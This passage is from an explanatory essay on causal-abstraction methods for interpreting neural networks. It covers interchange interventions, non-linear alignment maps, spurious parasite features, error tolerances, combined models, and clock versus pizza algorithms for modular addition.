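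The swap we tried on the hand-built network shows what the translation changes. On the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), S1 and S2 are both 1. On the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), S1 is 0 and S2 is 1. In P, copying the second check from the source into the base changes the answer from no to yes. Copying S2 in R changes nothing, because S2 is 1 in both runs. But B2 is 0 in the base and 1 in the source. If we copy B2 and convert back, S2 becomes 0, a value it had in neither run, and R answers yes.

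In R, holding B2 at 0 means replacing S2's function with S1 XOR A4, although S2 did not depend on A4 before. One could fairly object that this rewires the circuit instead of testing it. The circuit with the idle variable D1, which Geiger and colleagues call M*, is a more extreme case, because even holding B1 there requires giving another variable a new function. In R, holding B1 only means holding S1, which the rest of R uses. The definition of implementation does not distinguish between the two cases.

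The crossed circuit Q, which did not fit even the single-check model, also translates into P. Replacing Q1 with Q1 XOR A2 XOR A3, and Q2 with Q2 XOR A2 XOR A3, gives the two checks of P, and C is still their XNOR. The counting circuit T does not translate into P, but only because no invertible map can split its one five-valued variable into two separate bits. Translation raises the number of circuits P fits from one to three of the four, without changing P's level of detail.

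### Any algorithm in any network that solves the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a much more general result of this kind. Its alignments can use any invertible map, however complicated, as long as the map works within one layer at a time and doesn't change the inputs or the output.

Working within one layer is often not a serious restriction. Suppose we build R as a layered network whose first layer holds S1 and copies of A3 and A4, and whose second layer holds S2 and a copy of A4. No map of the second layer can recover B2, because S2 and A4 don't determine A3. In the first layer, however, we can replace the copy of A3 with the XNOR of A3 and A4. That layer then contains both B1 and B2, so P fits.

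The theorem has five conditions:

- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same values in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the neurons leads to each possible output, without a tie for first place.
- The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
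- The network solves the task.

If they hold, any algorithm for the task fits the network under some alignment. The result covers the interventions researchers test in practice, which use values that an input can produce, either directly or after earlier swaps.

In a small case that shows the idea of the proof, the sixteen inputs of the equality task are numbered and the layer has three neurons. Each input produces a different set of activations, so an invertible map can turn the activations for input 5 into (5, 5, 5), those for input 9 into (9, 9, 9), and so on. The first number represents B1, the second represents B2, and the third is a spare. B1 is read by taking the first number and computing the value P gives B1 on that input.

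Copying B1 from input 5 into a run on input 9 gives (5, 9, 9). No input produces this combination, so we can still choose which setting of the real neurons it corresponds to. We choose one from which the network gives the same answer as P with B1 from input 5 and B2 from input 9. The third condition guarantees that such a setting exists. Settings very close to it lead to the same output, so there are enough for every combination to have its own, and the map stays invertible. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer, and the spare neuron preserves the information that later steps need.

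This result doesn't depend on how the network computes its answers, because the right response to each swap comes from what amounts to a lookup table inside the map. Sun and Toneva's theorem shows that any two networks with the same behaviour count as equivalent when the level of detail is left open. Here the level can be as detailed as the network's size allows, and the verdict is still always yes.

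The second condition offers some protection, because a map can't recover information that the network has discarded. In the hand-built network, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both leave all eight hidden neurons at 0, but A1 equals A3 only in the first. So no map confined to a hidden layer can make that network run the crossed circuit.

Language models probably don't offer this protection. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random, before training, if rounding is ignored. The third condition is less certain to hold, since a model with a large vocabulary can have words that it never ranks first, whatever its internal state, though this seems rare in practice.

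### What the learned maps achieved

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports distributed alignment searches that test whether training can find one, using three alignment classes. The narrowest uses groups of whole neurons. The next uses rotations of a layer (strictly, orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections). The widest uses a reversible neural network, which can compute a complicated non-linear map and run it backwards.

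The first task was hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of four decimals, and a small network solved the task with over 99 percent accuracy. The researchers tested P, the single-check model, and a third high-level model that copies the first object into an intermediate variable, then works out the answer from that copy and the other three objects in one step.

Whole neurons generally gave the lowest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). With rotations, IIA for P and the single-check model dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two checks are easier to find early in the network. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. A researcher who used only non-linear maps would have missed this evidence about where the network keeps its intermediate results.

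The second task was indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one binary intermediate variable, which records whether the names reappear in their original order or in reverse. The researchers ran the tests on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with between 31 and 410 million parameters.

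| Network and high-level model | Rotations | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Equality network, trained; P or the single check | Substantial drop in the third layer | Near the maximum in every layer |
| Equality network, trained; copy of the first object | About 50% | About 50% |
| Equality network, random weights; P | Lower, and rises as training proceeds | Over 80% with the most complex map |
| Pythia 410M, fully trained; order of names | Close to 100% | Near 100% |
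| Pythia 410M, random weights; order of names | Low, like the model's own accuracy | Near 100% with an eight-layer map |

The results for random weights are the most troubling. Pythia 410M only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, yet the eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. The 31M and 70M models never learned the task, but the high-level model could still be aligned with them, perfectly before training and somewhat less well afterwards.

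A network that gets the task wrong can still score 100 percent, even though the theorem requires a network that solves it, because IIA scores the network after a swap, when the alignment map has already changed its internal state. If the base and the source were the same input, the swap would change nothing and the network's own wrong answer would lower the score. But such pairs are rare in a large random sample, so the score is almost no evidence of how the network behaves without a swap.

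Geiger and colleagues say that the maps were hard to learn. This difficulty arose with the model that copies the first object, while the scores near 100 percent came from other maps. The copying model stayed at about 50 percent, no better than guessing, even with a ten-layer map. Follow-up experiments suggested that the network's hidden values still identify the first object, but that the map was too small to use this information. That seems plausible because, after a swap, either the network or the map has to compare the new first object with the base's second object. If the network has already made its comparison, the map must do the work itself, whereas for P it only has to move a yes or a no.

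Learning also failed when the names changed. In the main experiments, the researchers tested the maps on swaps that they had not used for training, so the high scores don't come just from memorising pairs. But when the training and test sentences had no names in common, IIA on the test sentences was low. It was therefore easy to learn maps that work for familiar names but hard to learn ones that carry over to new names. Both accounts are right about some of the experiments, and the theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs.

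### Would linear maps be safe?

One possible fix is to restrict the alignment class, for example to rotations. The Pythia results give this some support, since IIA under rotations rose along with the model's own accuracy, while the eight-layer map scored near 100 percent throughout. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* acknowledges the appeal of this argument but reports no way to formalize it. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can supply part of the solution to the task.

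Researchers had a similar dispute over probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's internal values. A powerful probe can learn the variable by itself, while a weak one can miss information that the network contains. Researchers proposed measuring this trade-off, or checking how much a probe could memorise, but never agreed on the right size of probe. The cautious advice for alignments is to use linear maps if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise to examine how the fit changes with the complexity of the map.

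Linear maps can also produce spurious fits, as the thought experiment that opens *Parasite Features* shows. In it, a language model matches verbs to subjects correctly, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and a direction inside the model controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The model is then given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model doesn't run an algorithm that uses a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman", but an alignment can make it look as if gender controls the verb.

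For example, suppose the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the new neuron is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). A rotation can make the diagonal between the two directions a single variable. Copying that variable from the woman to the man raises both of his coordinates by 3. His state becomes (0, 2), and the verb turns plural. The swap has made a difference in gender change the verb, even though gender had no effect in the original model.

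If the neuron took only the values −1 and +1, the same swap would move the verb coordinate from −1 to 0, not far enough to make it clearly plural. Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can enlarge a difference, because it can read the value along one direction and write it back along another with a different strength.

*Parasite Features* defines a parasite feature as an alignment that links a direction separating the inputs, as gender does here, with a direction steering the output, when the two are causally independent in the model's normal operation. The definition of "causally independent" is partly informal. The paper counts two directions as independent if they concern unrelated features of the training data, or if moving along one does not shift the point at which the other changes the output.

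The paper also proves that a linear map can link the two directions whenever they are not parallel and

gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / (2 × separation).

The gap is the smallest distance between any state and the points on the steering direction where the output changes. The threshold is how far those points lie from the middle, and the reach is the furthest any normal state goes. The spread is how much inputs of one class differ along the separating direction, and the separation is how far each class is from the midpoint. Inputs must form tight, well-separated clusters, so that swaps between clusters change the output and swaps within a cluster don't. A stricter condition is enough for rotations.

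The proof also assumes, without listing it as a requirement, that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. It needs this because it treats an unchanged answer as correct when both inputs belong to the same class. The assumption holds for addition but not for the gender example, where the model correctly uses a singular verb after "the woman". For that task, the experiments counted a swap between two subjects of the same gender as successful if it did not change the verb preference.

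Researchers trained maps on real language models, without adding a neuron, to make gender control the verb. Each map was a rotation followed by a two-dimensional linear map, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map changed the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, with a factor of about 13. A genuine relation, in which the subject's number controls the verb, gave a factor of about 74 in Pythia 1B. The spurious effects are weaker, but someone who didn't know that the gender rule was absurd could easily mistake them for a discovery.

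The addition experiment is more worrying because the algorithm is sensible. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99 percent of two-digit additions, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the variable's value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using rotations failed to find such a variable, but a search using the more flexible maps found one that worked well in layer 20.

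Two checks suggest that this variable is spurious. Removing the two dimensions from the layer lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. If the model depended on these dimensions for carrying, we would expect many more errors, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits need a carry. This check is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by some other number, and succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time for every number from 1 to 9. It is implausible that the model adds 7 when it carries, so the success with 10 is also weak evidence of how it carries.

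Researchers disagree about whether using an otherwise idle direction makes a swap misleading. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using them is not a mistake in itself. *Parasite Features* avoids that objection by requiring only that the two directions be unrelated, whether or not either is idle. Its argument then depends on showing that they are unrelated, which a high IIA can't do.

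### Two algorithms, one perfect score

The same freedom that can make an algorithm fit a network that doesn't seem to run it also lets several algorithms fit one network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this and also showed that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network. R is a small example. It fits its own description perfectly and, under the translation, P as well. The two descriptions disagree about whether anything compares A3 with A4 before the last step, and no swap that P allows can show which is right.

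A poor choice of inputs can have the same effect without any translation. Suppose we test whether the crossed circuit Q runs P, with Q1 standing for B1 and Q2 for B2, but use only the eight inputs where A2 equals A3. On these inputs, comparing A1 with A3 gives the same result as comparing A1 with A2, and comparing A2 with A4 gives the same result as comparing A3 with A4. So all 64 pairs of base and source agree with P, and IIA is 1.

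The other eight inputs also give a perfect score. On these inputs, Q1 and Q2 are both the opposite of P's checks, and the final XNOR cancels the two reversals. A swap fails exactly when it is between the two halves, so 128 of the 256 pairs in the full set of inputs match. This gives an IIA of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Adding detail to the high-level model would not help in this case, because P is already the full model and it passes. Someone who knows both circuits can see what the inputs leave out. With a language model, researchers usually build test sentences from a few templates, and any regularity in the templates could hide a wrong pairing in the same way.

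### Rocks, walls and networks

Philosophers faced this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. An early answer, which Geiger and colleagues trace to Hilary Putnam in 1967, required only some mapping from the object's states to the program's states, with matching transitions. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that this requirement is so weak that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a fixed set of states. The rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so one can label its first state as the machine's first state, its second as the machine's second, and so on. John Searle made a similar point in 1990, arguing that by this standard the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

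David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the mapping must hold both for the states the object actually passed through and for those it would have passed through under other conditions. He added that a program's state usually has several components. To run the program, an object needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

The maps in the theorem resemble Putnam's labels, because both come from a list of states and don't depend on how the system works. But the maps meet more of Chalmers's first demand than Putnam's labels do, since they predict the result of every swap between every pair of inputs, including combinations that never arise by themselves. The network must also solve the task, which a rock doesn't do. The maps fail the demand for separate parts. In the three-neuron example, each number identifies the whole input, so the parts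 aren't really separate.

Constructive abstraction without translation is close to what Chalmers asked for, because each high-level variable gets its own group of neurons. Restricting the alignment class therefore applies his answer to neural networks. But a class wide enough for trained networks includes rotations, which are enough to let in some parasite features. Nobody has derived a boundary that admits every genuine alignment and excludes the rest.

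The alternative is to accept a minimal notion of implementation but require more than implementation from an explanation. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best explored together with generalisation and prediction. On this view, R implements P, but that alone is not a good reason to explain R as P. For example, holding S2 at 0 makes R's answer the opposite of A4. This follows directly from R's own description. To get the same prediction from P, one has to replace the function for B2 with B1 XOR A4, which no longer compares A3 and A4.

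## How does the measured fit change as the model gains detail?

A more detailed model is harder to fit exactly, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on trained networks often falls as researchers add variables to the high-level model. It can also stay level or rise, because the score depends on the search for an alignment and the choice of swaps as well as on the network.

### One check or two

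When Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023, they scored both P and the single-check model on networks trained for hierarchical equality. The networks had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons and made no mistakes on the task. These are the scores for the widest alignments they tried, which gave each high-level variable half of a layer's dimensions:

| Layer | 16 neurons, P | 16 neurons, single check | 32 neurons, P | 32 neurons, single check |
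|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In the first layer, P did at least as well as the single-check model in all six combinations of layer width and alignment width. With 16 neurons it did clearly better, but the network alone can't explain that difference. A rotation that gives each check its own dimensions also gives the first check its own dimensions, so an alignment scoring close to 1.00 should exist for the single-check model too. The search probably missed it, although the two scores also average over different swaps. A learned score is only a lower limit on the best possible fit, and the search may fall further short of that fit at one level of detail than at another.

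From the second layer on, both scores drop towards 0.50, which is chance level, perhaps because the network has already merged the two checks into an answer. The trivial model would score 1.00 at every layer.

Geiger and colleagues found a different pattern in BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. Talking to someone in a taxi implies talking to someone in a car, but "not" reverses the direction, so not talking to someone in a car implies not talking to someone in a taxi. One high-level model had a single variable for whether the first of the differing words implies the second. Another added a variable for whether the sentence contains a negation. In layer 7, the extra variable lowered the best score from 0.91 to 0.67. In layer 9, it did not lower the score, and both models reached 1.00.

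A perfect score also doesn't show whether the network would fit an even finer model. Geiger and colleagues applied a second rotation to the dimensions they had found for each comparison, searching for the identity of one of the things compared. In the equality networks this search scored about 0.50, so the first layer seems to hold the result of the comparison without the objects. In BERT it scored 0.97 or 0.98. The dimensions that had seemed to hold a yes or no about two words held something closer to a record of the words themselves, which later layers could still compare.

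### Four algorithms for one price check

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to output yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca got 85 percent right. Their version of the search also learned the number of dimensions for each variable, which earlier researchers had to set by hand.

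Four different algorithms can solve the task. The first checks only the lower bound in an intermediate step and does the rest when computing the output. The second checks both bounds separately. The third computes the midpoint of the two bounds and checks whether the amount is close enough to it. The fourth carries both bounds forward as a single interval.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Rescaled score |
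|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Above the lower bound? Below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.4 |
| The interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.5 |

The last column rescales the scores so that the random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's own accuracy is 1, as Wu and colleagues do when they colour their heat maps. On this scale the lower two algorithms fit about half as well as the upper two, a much larger difference than in the raw scores.

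The two-variable model fits better than two of the one-variable models, so the number of variables does not explain the ranking. But one variable can contain more detail than two, because the midpoint and the interval can each take many values, while a check takes only two.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the two bounds, and they call the midpoint and interval models inaccurate. The evidence is weaker against the interval model than against the midpoint model, because the prompt states the bounds before the amount and, apart from one control position, they searched only from the amount's first digit onwards. Alpaca could represent the interval at those earlier words and use it to make the checks later. The interval model and the bound checks would then describe different stages of one computation.

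### Why scores at different levels don't compare

The trivial model has no intermediate variables to swap, so its IIA is just the network's accuracy on the task. Each variable added to it brings new swaps, and any of them can fail. The circuit R, which takes the inputs one after another, makes the effect easy to count. Let S1 stand for B1 and S2 for B2, with no translation:

| What we swap in R | Number of runs | Share that matches P |
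|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1.00 |
| B1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| B2 | 256 | 0.50 |
| B1 and B2, from two sources | 4,096 | 0.50 |

The trivial model has to pass only the first row and the single-check model only the first two, so both score 1.00. P has to pass all four, and its score on the same circuit depends on which swaps we use. The score is 0.75 if we average the two single swaps and 0.50 if we always swap both variables.

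If we keep the existing part of the alignment when we add a variable, the number of failed swaps cannot fall. If the network makes no errors on the task, the trivial model scores 1.00, the highest possible score. A researcher who picks the level with the highest IIA will therefore choose the trivial model or one that ties with it.

The share of failed swaps, unlike their number, can fall when a network makes errors. The trivial model would score 0.85 on Alpaca, below the 0.90 of the lower-bound check. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap occasionally puts the network in a better state than the one it started in. The effect is larger on 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, where the trivial model would score 0 by construction and the two-bound model scored 0.71. They take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails. But the question has two possible answers, so if swaps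 reverse the correct answer about half the time, the right comparison is about 0.50, not 0. An alignment that does nothing would reach that score because Alpaca would repeat its earlier mistake, which counts as correct whenever the swap reverses the answer.

Subtracting a chance baseline solves part of the problem. In a network without errors, if a swap should change the answer in a share p of cases, an alignment with no effect scores 1 − p. Variables that rarely change the answer therefore score high even when the alignment has no effect, which is why the midpoint and the interval have a baseline of 0.60. But coarse models still have an advantage after the correction. The trivial model scores exactly 1 on the rescaled version, and on Alpaca the lower-bound check still scores higher than the pair of checks that includes it.

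Scoring each variable separately is more informative than giving one overall score. In R, a single score of 0.75 would hide that B1 fits perfectly while B2 fits no better than a coin toss. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) was an early paper to score variables separately. For each intermediate variable in a model of sentence reasoning, it looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. Separate scores can still miss failures that appear only when two variables change together, so joint swaps need their own row.

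Running the search on a random network shows how much of a score it can produce without any learned algorithm. When Geiger and colleagues tried this on untrained equality networks, the search could not raise IIA in small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They presented this as a check that the search can't construct entirely new behaviour. It also means that a baseline from a narrow network doesn't apply to a wide one.

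Wu and colleagues tried the same with an untrained copy of LLaMA, the model Alpaca was made from. Their best alignment scored 0.69, about the same as always giving the more common answer (0.66). They could equally well find an alignment that pushed the network towards the words "dog" and "give". When they applied the alignment to new prompts, its score fell to 0. On Alpaca, an alignment learned with one pair of prices scored 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on another. It scored 0.83 when "yes" and "no" were replaced with "True" and "False". Scores on new prompts separated the trained network from the untrained one far better than scores on the original prompts did.

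### How much error to allow

Researchers still have to decide when the corrected score is high enough. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, formalize this decision with a tolerance, α. A high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if the state it predicts is never more than α away from the state the network produces, on a chosen measure of distance. Setting α = 0 gives the exact definition.

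They let the user choose the distance measure, because people care about different errors. In their example, a researcher with no interest in predicting gender can give errors about gender a weight of 0, while another researcher does the same with height. They also offer less strict ways to combine the errors, such as averaging over inputs while still taking the worst intervention, or counting only how often a serious error occurs.

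A constructed example shows how much these choices matter. The first network is P. The second network, W, computes B1, B2 and their XNOR exactly as P does, but it also has a shortcut variable, E, which reads all four inputs directly and forces a yes whenever both pairs match. Yes is the right answer for those inputs, so W still gets all sixteen inputs right.

The shortcut's effect shows up only under swaps. If the base is (0, 0, 0, 0) and we copy B1 = 0 from another input, P outputs no, but E still makes W output yes. Four of the sixteen bases trigger the shortcut, and half of the sixteen sources have B1 = 0, so 4 × 8 = 32 of the 256 swaps fail, or 12.5 percent. Swapping B2, or both variables from two sources, gives the same rate.

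If we tolerate 5 percent errors, P fits the first network but not W, so the two networks run different algorithms at this level. If we tolerate 20 percent, P fits both networks, so they run the same algorithm. Only the tolerance changes between the two cases, while the networks, the high-level model, the alignment and the inputs stay the same.

| How we add up the errors | Error of W | 5% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
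|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all swaps | 12.5% | different | same |
| Average over inputs, for the worst intervention | 25% | different | different |
| Worst single case | 100% | different | different |

The worst intervention holds B1 at 0, which makes W wrong on all four inputs that trigger the shortcut. In the worst single case, W outputs "no" where P outputs "yes", or the reverse, which is the largest possible error with two answers.

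The mix of inputs can also reverse the verdict. If both pairs matched in only 4 percent of the test inputs, with the other twelve inputs equally common, B1 swaps would fail about 2.6 percent of the time, and W would pass at the stricter tolerance too.

Under a loose tolerance, two networks can also both count as running P without closely resembling each other. If each fails a different 20 percent of the swaps, they agree on only 60 percent.

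The same error tolerance also means different things at different levels of detail. Beckers and colleagues show that when one low-level model approximates another to within α, a high-level model that fits one of them exactly may miss the other by more than α. The size of the miss depends on how merging values increases or reduces the errors. In the counting circuit T, for example, a count that is off by two is a larger error than a count that is off by one. If we keep only whether the count is even, being off by two makes no difference, but being off by one gives the wrong answer.

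### Different models for different inputs

An average of 12.5 percent doesn't show that W behaves exactly like P on twelve inputs but not on the other four. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) starts from this problem. If 70 percent of swaps succeed, the high-level model could be mostly right, or it could be misleading about the whole network. Pîslar and colleagues considered the 2021 approach of finding a set of inputs with no failures too rigid, because a single failed swap rules out an input pair.

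They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10 without errors. Each candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which held one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. In the last of these, which they call the trivial model, the variable already contains the answer and the output only copies it. The trivial model scored 1.00 in every layer.

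The models that hold a single number fitted well up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the trivial model fitted. Between those layers, no non-trivial model was fully accurate, but X + Y fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y. GPT-2 seemed to switch from one stage of the addition to the next at different layers for different inputs.

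Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different inputs fall under different models. A combined model contains the intermediate variables of several simple ones, and the input decides which of them are active. It might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and use the trivial model for anything larger. They define the strength of such a hypothesis as the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model:

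strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

In this example the strength is 0.6, because X is above 6 for 400 of the 1,000 possible inputs.

For each simple model, they score every pair of inputs in both directions, rank the inputs by how well their swaps worked, and add them one at a time as long as the average IIA, their measure of faithfulness, stays above a chosen level. They find the model that covers the most inputs, assign those inputs to it, and repeat the procedure on the rest. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model. For W, a perfect division assigns twelve of the sixteen inputs to P, for a strength of 0.75. At a faithfulness of 0.8, all sixteen can go to P.

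Pîslar and colleagues measured the same trade-off in GPT-2. In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required faithfulness was between 0.9 and 1, but the advantage disappeared at 0.8. The effect was clearer in layer 10 of a second network, trained to evaluate short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When no failures were allowed, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while two combined models covered 75 and 88 percent. When the required faithfulness was 0.8, every model covered all the inputs.

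Unlike IIA alone, strength penalizes the trivial model, which is perfectly faithful but has a strength of 0. However, strength measures how many inputs have some non-trivial model, regardless of how detailed that model is, so an algorithm with one binary check and an algorithm with ten steps get the same strength if they cover the same inputs.

Dividing up the inputs can also hide failures. The crossed circuit Q fails to match P only when a swap pairs an input where A2 equals A3 with one where it doesn't. A combined model could therefore assign one of these halves to P and reach a strength of 0.5 with no errors, even though Q never compares A1 with A2. The procedure also selects and scores inputs using the same swaps, so the reported coverage is probably too high. A test on new inputs would show whether the divisions reflect something in the network.

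### Treating lost detail as chance

Another option is to keep a single coarse model for all inputs and fill in the lost detail at random, as with T's count of "3 or more". *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* calls the result a projected abstraction.

The paper's main example has two insurance companies and three plans. Two plans are cheap and one is expensive. One cheap plan pays out on 90 percent of claims and the other on 10 percent, so "choose a cheap plan" has no single effect. Among customers with cheap plans, the first company sells the good one to 80 percent and the second company to only 20 percent. For the first company, the chance that a cheap plan pays is

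0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and the same sum for the second company gives 0.26.

Before the merge, the company affected claims only through the plan. Afterwards, the high-level model also needs a direct link from company to claim, because knowing that a plan is cheap is no longer enough to determine how good it is. Reducing the number of values has made the pattern of causes more complicated. A researcher who tested the coarse model without that link would find a poor fit and might wrongly attribute it to the network.

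With the extra links in place, the construction works for any way of merging values and agrees with the low-level model on every question about the high-level variables. The 42 groupings of T's count that gave no valid exact model therefore become usable. Testing them requires comparing how often each answer occurs over many runs instead of using IIA, because a single output can't match or contradict a prediction of 74 percent.

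These frequencies depend on the inputs as well as on the computation, which makes it hard to compare two networks. If the first company sold its cheap plans in the same proportions as the second, its figure would fall from 0.74 to 0.26, even though what the plans cover hadn't changed. Similarly, two copies of one network could get different projected models just because researchers tested them on different data.

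## Do networks trained on modular addition use one algorithm or several?

Modular addition starts again from 0 when the sum reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 gives 1. Researchers have trained many small networks on this task but disagree about whether the networks all run the same algorithm. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers describe the networks in different amounts of detail, but part of it is about what one particular network computes.

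### Numbers on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to compute a + b mod 59, a task with 3,481 possible input pairs. They used 80 percent of the pairs for training and discarded any network that made mistakes on the rest. Each network first converts each input number into an embedding, which is a list of learned values.

Nanda and colleagues had already found that such networks arrange the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number t sits at the point

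(cos(wt), sin(wt)), with w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. If k is 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, as on a clock face. If k is 17 and p is 59, going from t to t + 1 moves 17/59 of the way around the circle. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies. It adds their contributions to get a score, or logit, for each possible answer c, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

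### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues describe two ways of getting from the points for a and b to an answer. The clock algorithm, which they credit to Nanda and colleagues, adds the two angles. With coordinates, this takes multiplication:

- cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))
- sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

Comparing the result with the point for c gives the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

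The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which takes only addition:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos x| − |sin x| is roughly cos 2x, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The logit for c is then approximately

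|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the length of the midpoint, which shrinks as the two points move apart.

With p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next. For 10 + 3, the clock adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is equivalent to 30 degrees, the position of 1. The pizza averages the points (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) to get (0.25, 0.07). This midpoint lies at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30 degrees. The two algorithms give the same answer, but the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre.

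| Inputs | Right answer | Clock's logit for it | Pizza's logit for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true for 2 and 8, whose sum is 10, so the pizza algorithm does not distinguish these sums. With an odd p, no two points are exactly opposite, but at p = 59 the length can still fall to about 0.03. A network can compensate by using several circles, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

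### How the researchers told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that differed in their attention, the mechanism that controls how much each input position contributes to another. The first was a standard transformer, where these contributions depend on the inputs, so attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. In the second, the researchers fixed all the contributions at 1, so attention only adds.

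They used two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the effect on the logits of a small change to the embedding of a and the effect of the same change to the embedding of b. It should be close to 1 for a pizza, which only uses the sum of the embeddings, and lower for a clock, where the effect of changing a depends on b.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 when a − b completely determines the logit. Zhong and colleagues say that pizzas typically score below 0.4 and clocks above it.

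| Measure | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the six main embedding dimensions | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from an intervention in which the researchers kept only the six embedding dimensions that varied most, which held three circles. They also kept one circle at a time. The constant-attention network got only 32.8 percent of sums right with one of its circles, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle left, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent.

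To see when each algorithm appears, the researchers trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. Most networks learned the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the clock algorithm when it was mostly standard, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards standard attention. After several tries, the researchers found a network of width 1,024 that learned the pizza algorithm with fully standard attention, so the architecture alone does not determine the algorithm.

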